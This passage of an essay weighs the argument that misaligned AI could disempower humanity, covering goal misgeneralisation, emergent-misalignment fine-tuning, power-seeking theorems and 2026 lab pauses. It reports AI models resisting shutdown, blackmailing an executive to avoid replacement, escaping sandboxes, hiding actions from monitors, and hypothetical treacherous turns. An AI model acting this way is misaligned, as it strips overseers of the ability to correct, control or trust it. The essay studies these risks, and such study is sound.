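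*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this point. If two substantially different goals fit the training cases equally well, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one in new situations. The paper applies this to honesty. Developers who want a system to report what it believes might reward answers that human evaluators judge to be true. A system that predicts the evaluators' judgments would then earn the same reward as an honest one, even if the evaluators never make a mistake during training. The two systems would give different answers only when the evaluators would be wrong, which is when people would most need an honest answer. The proof shows that training can produce the system that predicts judgments instead of the honest one, but it doesn't establish how often this will happen.

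### Understanding a value and acting on it

The boat and the shields involve very simple systems. Russell gives a more frightening example, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, what it would do as a superintelligence with that sole aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it answered no, because the point was to save lives and prevent suffering.

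Thorstad concludes that people cannot assume a superintelligence would have a primitive understanding of morality or of instructions. He accepts that some misalignment is likely, but a system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that systems will care far too little about people losing control of their future, and he thinks no known case of misgeneralisation comes close to showing this.

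This is a good answer to stories in which a machine causes a disaster by taking its instructions too literally, but a weaker answer to the worry about goals, because a machine could understand a value without being motivated by it. A successful con artist understands very well what his victims care about. GPT-4o's reply shows that it could identify the right answer, but the reply is only modest evidence of what a far more capable system would do. Still, a system that already represents human values should be easier to train to act on them than one that has to learn them from scratch.

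### What experiments have found

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested which goals agents learn when their training is consistent with more than one. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small computer-generated mazes. Twelve agents were trained on one goal throughout, and another 96 had a second stage of training, usually with a different goal. Brown and Young then put each of the 108 agents in mazes containing two objects and recorded which object it reached first, in 100 attempts at each of 276 pairs.

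The training had not specified how the agents should choose between two unfamiliar objects, yet each agent chose much as if it had ranked them. Brown and Young gave every object a score based on some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even when the second stage did not reward them.

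These agents had coherent preferences that nobody had chosen for them, but Brown and Young could predict those preferences fairly well from the agents' training histories with a simple model. Early goals might also persist in language models, which companies train in stages too. This could help or harm people, depending on whether the values that survive later training are good or bad. Agents that chase coloured shapes are weak evidence of which is more likely.

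*Utility Engineering* (2025) claims to have found coherent systems of values in language models that go beyond repeating biases in the training data. The paper elicits a model's preferences and then calculates how much value the model appears to place on each outcome. Consistent answers suggest that there is something to measure, but a model's stated preferences between imaginary outcomes may not match what it does when carrying out a task.

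More worrying evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, the model that gave Thorstad a reassuring answer about cancer, and fine-tuned it to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that AI should enslave humans. When the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The model seems to have learned something about the intention behind the code and applied it elsewhere.

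Others have since found the same effect, known as emergent misalignment, with different models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity as it answered, in a direction they had associated with honesty in the original model. Depending on the method, this raised the honesty score to between 74.6% and 79.4%, well above the original model's, but about a fifth to a quarter of answers were still misaligned.

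The original model's "honesty" direction still worked after the harmful training, which suggests that the training made the model behave less honestly but left its representation of honesty largely intact. This is roughly what one would expect if understanding a value and acting on it are separate. It also suggests that developers may be able to repair some of the damage without teaching the value again.

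The damage is uneven and partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity when it read a question before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. They also tested whether changing the training schedule could let a model learn its narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere, but found no strong example of this.

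Checking the training data may not be enough to prevent the problem. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing a number with known bad associations, such as 666 or 187 (the California penal code section on murder). Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned, even though a person reading them would have seen nothing wrong.

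In all these fine-tuning experiments, the researchers deliberately used harmful examples, which a company would try to avoid. The experiments show that training can give a capable language model broad tendencies that its examples never spelled out, so Thorstad is wrong if he thinks this happens only in very simple systems. They do not show that ordinary training will give a model a lasting goal that conflicts with human survival. A model that says AI should enslave humans may only be imitating villains in its training data, and making that statement is very different from planning to act on it.

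## Whether machines with the wrong goals would seek power

A system with the wrong goal is not necessarily dangerous; one that cared far too much about tidy spreadsheets might only be annoying. The argument therefore needs a reason to expect that systems with very different wrong goals would compete with people for control. The usual reason is that power is useful for achieving almost any goal. This is a good reason to think that many machines would have some use for power, but a much weaker reason to think that they would take it from us.

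### Means that suit many ends

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagines a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. He warns that, unless its designers take special care, it will resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things because it can't win games while switched off and can win more of them with more computers. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something in the design counteracts them.

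Bostrom's 2012 paper turned this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. It lists five widely useful means: survival, unchanged final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares such means to fuel, which almost all drivers need to buy on the way to their different destinations. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) points out that most of the items on Bostrom's list are forms of power. An agent that survives can still affect the world, and one with money or knowledge can affect it more.

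An agent with a larger goal has more use for power. Russell points out that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that a coffee-fetching machine would need to survive only until it had done so. The paper treats broad goals as the greater concern. A machine that wanted to maximise a company's profits over the next 50 years would have reasons to survive and gather resources for all that time.

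### Having a use for power and taking it

Because such means are useful for so many goals, Bostrom concluded that they "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad denies that this follows. He separates three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Goal realisation: power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Goal pursuit: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
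- Catastrophic goal pursuit: many would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he is glad to receive a salary. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Even a selfish agent might not think power worth the trouble. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says a billion dollars would help him too, but he won't try to make it because he values the time more than the money and would probably fail.

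Some people reply that gaining power would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so this reply depends on an assumption about what the machine wants. He is right about downsides such as lost time, but the chance of failure is also a downside, and greater ability would reduce it whatever the machine wanted.

The risk argument depends on catastrophic goal pursuit, because the weaker claims could be true and the future still safe. A system that secretly used more computer time than its owners allowed would be seeking power, but people would still be in charge. Carlsmith's fifth premise is that power-seeking would grow until nearly everyone had lost control.

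Thorstad describes two ways a system might be willing to disempower people. It might care far too little about people losing control, or it might care so much about something else that it would accept the loss. Suppose a system gives each theorem it proves a value of 1 and human disempowerment a value of minus a million. It would not take over to prove a thousand more theorems, but it would to prove ten million more. If it were satisfied after a hundred theorems, it would never find a takeover worthwhile. So a strong aversion to harming people might not be enough to prevent a takeover if a system's main goal had no upper limit.

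Thorstad thinks most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing, but that is only partly reassuring, because very few people have ever had the chance, and dictators who gain nearly total power over a country often fight to keep it. He also sets a higher bar than Carlsmith's argument has to meet, since it requires only some deployed systems to seek power on this scale. However, instrumental convergence was supposed to predict what agents would do when we know little about their goals. If only a few goals lead to a takeover, anyone making the argument also has to show that developers are likely to produce systems with one of those goals.

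Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power but do not necessarily destroy every competitor, perhaps because they value the welfare of foreigners at least modestly. The comparison is more reassuring about extinction than about disempowerment, because empires have often let conquered peoples live while taking control of their affairs.

### A proof about keeping options open

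Suppose people want to switch an agent off. If it lets them, there is one possible outcome. If it stays on, it can choose among three others. Nobody knows what the agent values, so we give each of the four outcomes a random value between 0 and 1. Each is equally likely to have the highest value, so the best outcome requires staying on three times in four, even though we haven't assumed that the agent fears death. If it could choose among 99 outcomes by staying on instead of three, the best outcome would require staying on 99 times in 100.

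*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves more general results of this kind. It represents an agent's world as a Markov decision process, which is a set of states, each with a reward, and a set of actions that move the agent between states. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

Turner and colleagues start with any set of rewards, which need not be random, and shuffle which state gets which. Suppose the rewards in the example above are 10, 4, 2 and 1. They can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In six of these, being off is worth 10, and in the other 18 the agent does best by staying on. The same is true of any four different numbers. When the researchers write that something holds for "most" reward functions, they mean that it holds for most of these shuffles.

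They also define a measure of power:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and R(s) is the reward in that state. V* is the total reward an optimal policy would collect from there. γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher γ gives later rewards more weight. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

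In the example, if every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the switched-off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. The state from which the agent can choose among three outcomes has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

Pac-Man is a larger example. If a ghost is just to the player's left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. Most ways of assigning rewards to the states make it best to stay alive, though few of them resemble the game's actual scoring. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising their average reward over the long run "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that give future rewards a lot of weight would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. An agent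 that gave weight only to its next reward would have no reason to keep its later options open.

### What the proof leaves out about trained systems

Developers do not choose a system's goals at random. If training made 95 of 100 systems prefer to shut down when asked, those 95 would shut down, no matter how many other outcomes they could have reached.

Thorstad illustrates the problem with the example of an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He gives helping her a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping those values would make him a robber. He could also blackmail or murder her, so most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. But the number of crimes he could commit has almost no effect on how likely he is to commit one. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but reply that rewards that don't encourage harmful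 power-seeking may be hard to find. That may be true, but then the argument depends mainly on the difficulty of training, and counting outcomes adds little to it.

The count also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Thorstad suggests replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland had nine outcomes and staying in the real world had three, the same reasoning would lead the agent to choose Dreamland nine times out of 12. Developers could then make agents safe just by telling them about Dreamland. The obvious reply is that an intelligent agent would regard nine ways of counting sheep as much the same thing. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but anyone who gives it can no longer predict what an agent will do just by counting outcomes.

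The original results are also limited to optimal policies. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that trained agents may be far from optimal and that the real world, unlike the original model, is not fully observable. They found that much less capable decision-makers also tend to seek power, provided they can be redirected towards different goals. This answers the objection that no real system is optimal, but it is still a claim about most of the goals a system could have. Turner has since come to regard the emphasis on optimal policies as misleading.

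A system may also come to pursue a goal that differs from the reward it was trained on, as with the system that kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that theorists assume agents are intelligent enough to overpower humanity, yet model them with simple forms of reinforcement learning that capture only part of human thought. This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as a description of a future superintelligence. A simple model can still be right about one tendency, but it needs support from evidence about real systems.

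Even if a trained system did resist shutdown, it might not try to disempower anyone. An employee, for example, can avoid losing her job by doing it well. The theorems' definition of power is also very broad. If an agent wants to save the whales, anything that puts it in a better position to do so counts as gaining power. At most, then, the theorems support the claim that agents will pursue their goals.

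### Agents with random desires

Gallow grants two assumptions that many critics would reject. He imagines a perfectly rational superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible ones, and asks what it would probably do.

He shows that in a single choice between two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. This is consistent with the three-in-four result, which compares being off with the best of three other outcomes. Sia would be as likely to prefer being off as any particular one of those three, but staying on does better because any of the three could be the best.

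When there are more options or later choices to make, Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards:

- choices that leave less to chance
- keeping its current desires
- choices that give it more choices later.

He does not find a bias towards any of the other means on Bostrom's list, which are survival, resources, technology and greater intelligence.

The bias against chance arises because a gamble is worth the average of its possible results, so good and bad results partly cancel out. A sure thing is more likely to be extremely good or bad, and the best option on a list is often an extreme one. If Sia's values for different worlds all come from the same bell curve, the spread of values it might give a choice is proportional to √ΣP(W)², where P(W) is the probability that the choice leads to world W. The formula gives 1 for a sure thing and 0.5 for a gamble with four equally likely results. The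 effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses among three options with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

These biases can conflict. Sia would keep more choices open by surviving, but it might also leave more to chance, because it is hard to predict what a new and disruptive agent will do or what will happen to it. When asked online about such a case, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges another of the biases, arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals. If so, a rational machine would not necessarily resist people who tried to change its goals.

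Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe. If Sia's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources or developing new technology first would be irrational because that would delay the milk. But random desires may be a poor guide to real systems, which could be either less or more inclined to seek power. Developers try to avoid harmful goals, but they also have commercial reasons to build agents that can run a business for years, and such an agent would have more use for money and influence than one that fetches milk.

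### When nearly absolute power is within reach

Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence than Gallow or Thorstad. He also assumes that an agent is rational and that we know almost nothing about its goals. He defines the agent's power as the range of outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, that it can bring about.

Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose a stronger position than a weaker one, where the stronger position lets it do everything it could do in the weaker one and more. If the stronger position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would even take some risk to get it. Free information never weakens an agent's position in this sense, because the agent can always ignore it.

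Real choices are rarely so simple, because most options close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney shows that in some of these cases nobody can say which option gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent has to choose between two abilities:

- Veto: it can rule out one outcome, and each of the other three then has a chance of 1/3.
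- Boost: it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, and each of the other three then has a chance of 1/6.

An agent that is easy to please might value three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It would prefer the veto, which guarantees it a good outcome, to the boost, which gives it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. It would prefer the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of a good outcome, compared with 1/3 for the veto. So we could not use any general measure of power to predict which of the two abilities an agent with unknown goals would choose.

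This problem largely disappears if an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to guarantee any outcome it likes. Under Tarsney's assumptions, no agent would prefer any other position. Nobody will ever have power that complete, but nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. An agent might still decline it if getting it required a very large sacrifice, or if its prospects were already very good without it.

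The strength of the argument therefore depends partly on whether one system could gain an overwhelming lead. If it could, as some people expect from an intelligence explosion, instrumental convergence would be a serious reason for concern. If there were instead many powerful systems, companies and governments, seeking power would be riskier and might mean giving up other things the agent wanted. Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence might then be of relatively little use for predicting how agents would behave.

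He also notes that one agent's power does not always come at another's expense. If several friends are each happy to eat whatever pizza the others suggest, each has complete power over the order. They would compete only if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way. To argue that machines seeking power would disempower humans, one therefore has to show that the machines would want things people were unwilling to give them.

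### Taking power without wanting it

Defenders of the risk argument reply that an agent can take power without wanting it for its own sake. *Instrumental Convergence* describes the danger as indifference rather than malice. Loggers clear gorilla habitat without seeking power over gorillas. Similarly, a machine whose goal was to calculate as many digits of π as possible might take over the world's power stations only because it needed the electricity.

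This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine would need a politician's ambition to seek power, but a weaker one to Gallow and Thorstad, who already treat power as a means to other ends. The machine would still need a goal that required a lot of electricity, and it would have to care too little about the people who lost theirs. If the computers it already had were enough for calculating digits, it might leave the power stations alone.

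### What AI systems have done

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) tested whether models would let someone interrupt their work. They gave the models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. In an early version of the test, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Across later versions with more models, the highest rate of interference was 97%.

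Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused because they had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Schlatter and colleagues later reported that some of the models they tried still resisted despite clearer instructions.

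The models may have been trying to finish the problems. That would count against their having a survival instinct, but it would fit Omohundro's argument well, since his chess robot resists being turned off only because its goal is to win. The effect of clearer instructions is more reassuring, because a system determined to stay on under all circumstances would not stop resisting when an instruction was reworded.

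In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at fictional firms. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it with a system that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Telling models not to do such things made them less common but did not stop them. The researchers had deliberately given the models few other ways to achieve their goals, and they knew of no case of this happening in real use. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it stated that the situation was real (55%) than when it stated that it was in a test (6.5%).

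*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is sceptical of much of this research. It compares the work to studies in the 1960s and 1970s that claimed to have taught apes language, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and read human abilities into the animals' behaviour. This is a fair warning about words like "scheming". The criticism applies less to experiments that repeat a scenario many times and change one detail to measure its effect. But even those experiments do not show how often models would face such situations outside the laboratory. They are also at most evidence for goal pursuit, because neither the shutdown test nor the blackmail test gave a model any chance to gain lasting control over humanity.

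## Whether people could correct a failure in time

A machine that sought power would still have to keep it from people who wanted it back. When technology fails, people usually repair the damage and change the design. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why people would not do the same after an AI took power. Critics reply that people would get warnings and have many chances to step in. The events of 2026 offer some evidence on both views, though only from systems too weak to take over.

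### Damage that resists repair

Carlsmith argues that losing control of an AI system would differ from accidents such as plane crashes and reactor meltdowns, which do passive damage. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, wind and rain carried contamination across Europe. Hundreds of thousands of people worked on the clean-up, and some of the land is still unsafe, but the caesium spread only by physical processes and could be found with Geiger counters. An AI agent whose goals conflicted with ours would try to stop people from repairing the damage, and it might plan better than they could.

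Germs and computer viruses are closer comparisons because they copy themselves, but they do not plan. People eradicated smallpox partly because those who caught it soon had an obvious rash, so health workers could find each case and vaccinate everyone nearby. An intelligent opponent would try to hide any signs that could help people find it.

The contrast also explains why Carlsmith worries about power-seeking more than about other kinds of misalignment. A system with the wrong goal that did not seek power could still do great harm, but it could use only the power people had already given it, and it would not resist being switched off.

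People might still prevail against machines that actively oppose them. Burglars and fraudsters resist correction too, and societies contain most of them with locks, audits and police. Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor who cares only about his own income. The client pays him for his work and keeps him away from the company's bank account, and the law makes theft risky. These safeguards work unless the contractor is much better at hacking than the client is at security, so the danger depends on how capable the machines become.

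### Behaving well until resistance could succeed

An AI system with the wrong goals has reason to obey people until a takeover is likely enough to succeed. Suppose it values obeying at 20, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It does better to obey as long as its chance of success is below 20%. Until then it behaves just as a well-aligned system would, so its makers can learn little about its goals from its good conduct. Bostrom called the moment when such a system changes its behaviour the treacherous turn.

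Tests can fail for a similar reason. Carlsmith retells an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was studying simulated organisms that copied themselves and evolved. Ofria wanted to limit how fast they multiplied, so he measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that multiplied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop multiplying while it lasted. When Ofria varied the test to make it harder to recognise, they evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some of them slipped through. The organisms had no intentions, and evolved this way because the test favoured those that could pass it.

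A machine could deceive people in this way for long only if its goals were distant enough to make waiting worthwhile, it knew when people were watching, and it judged its own chances accurately. Early systems would probably make mistakes and get caught. Carlsmith expects such "warning shots", but he points out that a system clever enough to see why power is useful may also be clever enough to see why it should avoid detection. The period of clumsy attempts could then be short.

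### No second attempt

Flying became safe largely because investigators studied crashes. Crashes killed people on board, but the lessons protected later passengers. If an AI failure left machines permanently in control, people could not use what they learned from it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) say in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that if superintelligence poses an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

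Carlsmith compares the problem to storing an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone. The building that held such a virus should be able to survive a nuclear attack, which nobody expects of a bridge, because even a small chance of release would be too high. He finds the safety record of nuclear plants and of the laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs "very far from comforting".

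This applies only to failures large enough to be final. If a machine stole money or broke into another company's computers, people could stop it and try again. Other failures might be possible to correct, but too disruptive to be worth correcting. For example, if a system had made so many copies of itself that removing them would mean shutting down the internet, governments might choose to live with it. Carlsmith thinks people could end up sharing power with such systems, but he doubts the arrangement would be stable, because machines with long-term goals would have reason to keep seeking more power.

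Much therefore depends on whether people would learn enough from small failures to prevent one they could not recover from. They would learn less if developers were in a hurry.

### Why developers might not wait

Carlsmith argues that developers could give in to temptation even though they have a strong reason to be careful, since they would lose their own lives or freedom in a catastrophe. He imagines that scientists create chimpanzees far cleverer than people. The chimps will design vaccines and plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment, but they would seize power if that got them more food. In the next pandemic, somebody would put them to work. Politicians and companies that refused their help would lose to rivals that accepted it. Each use might add only a little risk, but the risks would accumulate.

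*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) quantifies this pressure. In each round of the experiment, two developers, A and B, choose whether to work safely or unsafely. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B works safely | B works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| A works safely | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| A works unsafely | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

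Developers A and B each get more by working unsafely, whatever the other does. If nothing could go wrong, both would be better off working unsafely, since each would get 2 instead of 1. But unsafe work adds to a developer's risk of losing everything. Over a whole race, two safe developers earn 59 for every 68 that two unsafe ones would earn if they avoided disaster. Once the accumulated risk passes about 13% (9/68), both would do better if both worked safely, yet each still gains in every round by working unsafely. As the title says, falling behind drives developers to work unsafely.

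In that game, the risk falls on the developer who takes it. An AI catastrophe would fall on everyone, and Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this makes the race harder to stop. If the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are:

Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

Here π is the chance that the leader's AGI is safe, V is the value of the prize, D is the loss from a catastrophe and I is the cost of deployment. If π is 0.5, V is 10, D is 50 and I is 1, the leader's expected payoff is −21 and the follower's is −25. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but going first is less bad than going second. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the payoffs are −246 and −250. The leader is still ahead by 4, because both face the same expected loss from a catastrophe.

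A developer that believes it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, going first reduces its expected loss by a tenth of D, the loss from a catastrophe, so the reason is stronger when the catastrophe would be worse. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

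Tan's conclusion depends on the rival deploying anyway. If waiting would lead the rival to wait too, the harm from a catastrophe matters again. Tan contrasts his model with a 2025 one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which describes the choice before a race has begun. In their model, mutual restraint can be stable if a developer would lose more from misalignment than it would gain by being first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also denies that racing is in a competitor's interest, arguing that the benefits may be smaller than they seem and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Tan's formulas also suggest a remedy, which is to guarantee the follower half the prize. Going first would then bring no advantage but would still carry the cost of deployment.

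Governments may feel the same pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. But races do not always destroy safety standards. Carlsmith points out that drug companies also benefit from being first, yet competition has not driven drug safety standards steadily down, possibly because of regulation, legal liability and market forces. These checks are harder to apply to a race between countries because no regulator has authority over both.

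### The checkpoints argument

Critics can accept all of this and still think that a catastrophe would require people to miss too many chances. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this view as the checkpoints argument, drawing on remarks by Pinker, by Blake Richards and his co-authors, and by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Before a superintelligence could destroy us, people would have to:

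- build it
- give up control of the resources it needs, such as energy and chips
- fully automate the economy
- give it access to weapons of mass destruction
- fail to switch it off once it became a threat.

People could intervene at any of these points. Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent and tamper-proof computer is "don't build one". Richards and his co-authors say that a superintelligence would want to preserve us because it would need us to keep it running, as we need plants to produce oxygen. Schmidt suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI were exterminating them and would turn it off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious use.

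Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists would offer little protection, because it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They see more promise in the decision whether to build it, but doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system in time or agree to stop. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading lab joined.

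This dismissal of the later checkpoints assumes that the machine is already far better than people at almost everything. A machine that was only somewhat better, and only at some things, would find it much harder to get around its need for power stations, chip factories and human staff. The checkpoints argument is therefore stronger if progress is slow.

However, people may not take the opportunity to intervene. Companies already automate factories to save money, and they are unlikely to treat each new automated factory as a decision about humanity's future. AI's dependence on people also offers less protection than Richards and his co-authors suggest, since people depend on plants for oxygen but still clear forests.

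### Warnings, rival machines and divided power

A series of smaller failures might persuade people to correct the problem. Carlsmith thinks recalls, new laws and international agreements could well be enough to prevent a catastrophe. He points out that accidents led the United States to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps too far, and that people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

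Climate change is a less encouraging example. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem has continued to grow. A warning can also lead to a repair that hides the fault. If developers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to tell only lies they will not catch. The developers would see fewer lies and might wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

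Another hope is that AI systems would restrain one another. People could use well-behaved AI to watch for misbehaving AI, much as banks already use software to detect fraud. Misaligned systems with different goals might also obstruct each other. But competition between AI systems protects people only if some of the systems serve human interests. Those systems may also be at a disadvantage, because making a system safe can be expensive or reduce its performance, and a reckless rival can skip that work. If most of the world's AI systems were copies of a few models, they might also share the same faults.

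Governments, courts, companies and armies also divide power, so a machine that fooled one would still face the others. This protection would weaken if they all came to rely on the same few AI systems. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger and thinks fears of an unstoppable takeover are overblown, according to TVW. If he is right about centralisation, it also threatens this division of power, which is one of the main reasons for confidence that people could stop a takeover.

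### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped work after some of the warnings in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for running AI.

On 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Putting the agreement into practice would be harder, according to the headline of ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). About a week later, another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after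 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used the September pause to let teams of AI agents attack its defences, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. People noticed a problem, stopped, made repairs and started again, roughly as the checkpoints argument predicts. The pause also undermines the pessimism that Swoboda and colleagues drew from the failed pause of 2023, because a leading lab has shown that it will stop even at some disadvantage to itself.

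But the September escape came only about a month after the August pause, so whatever OpenAI changed in August was not enough. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Outsiders therefore had to take OpenAI's word for them.

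Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI also said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. The pause would hardly have done so if all of OpenAI's rivals had stopped too.

Anthropic's delay at the end of November was different because no incident prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) says that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities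 to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following.

Smaller research projects continue at Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, admits that they will make up for some of the lost time. A six-week delay would also offset little of the recent increase in speed. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, a year with a complete six-week stop would still bring 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace. Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's security by January.

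A few hours after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI proposed limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass people, with new safeguards required before systems cross each successive threshold. It also asked for common standards, so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones. Amodei wants federal law to require outside testing and to let a regulator ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. Companies caught in the race described above would be expected to want such rules, since each would lose less ground by slowing down if the others had to slow down too. Some sceptics suspect that the companies talk of an AI doomsday to get rules that favour them over smaller competitors, and both motives could be at work.

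Tan predicted that disasters short of extinction would not deter developers, because the prize for winning would remain. The pauses are some evidence against this, but his model concerns the final decision to deploy AGI, which no company has yet faced. Stopping for 11 days to repair a system whose failure has already been detected is much easier than giving up a system that seems to work and that a rival may soon match.

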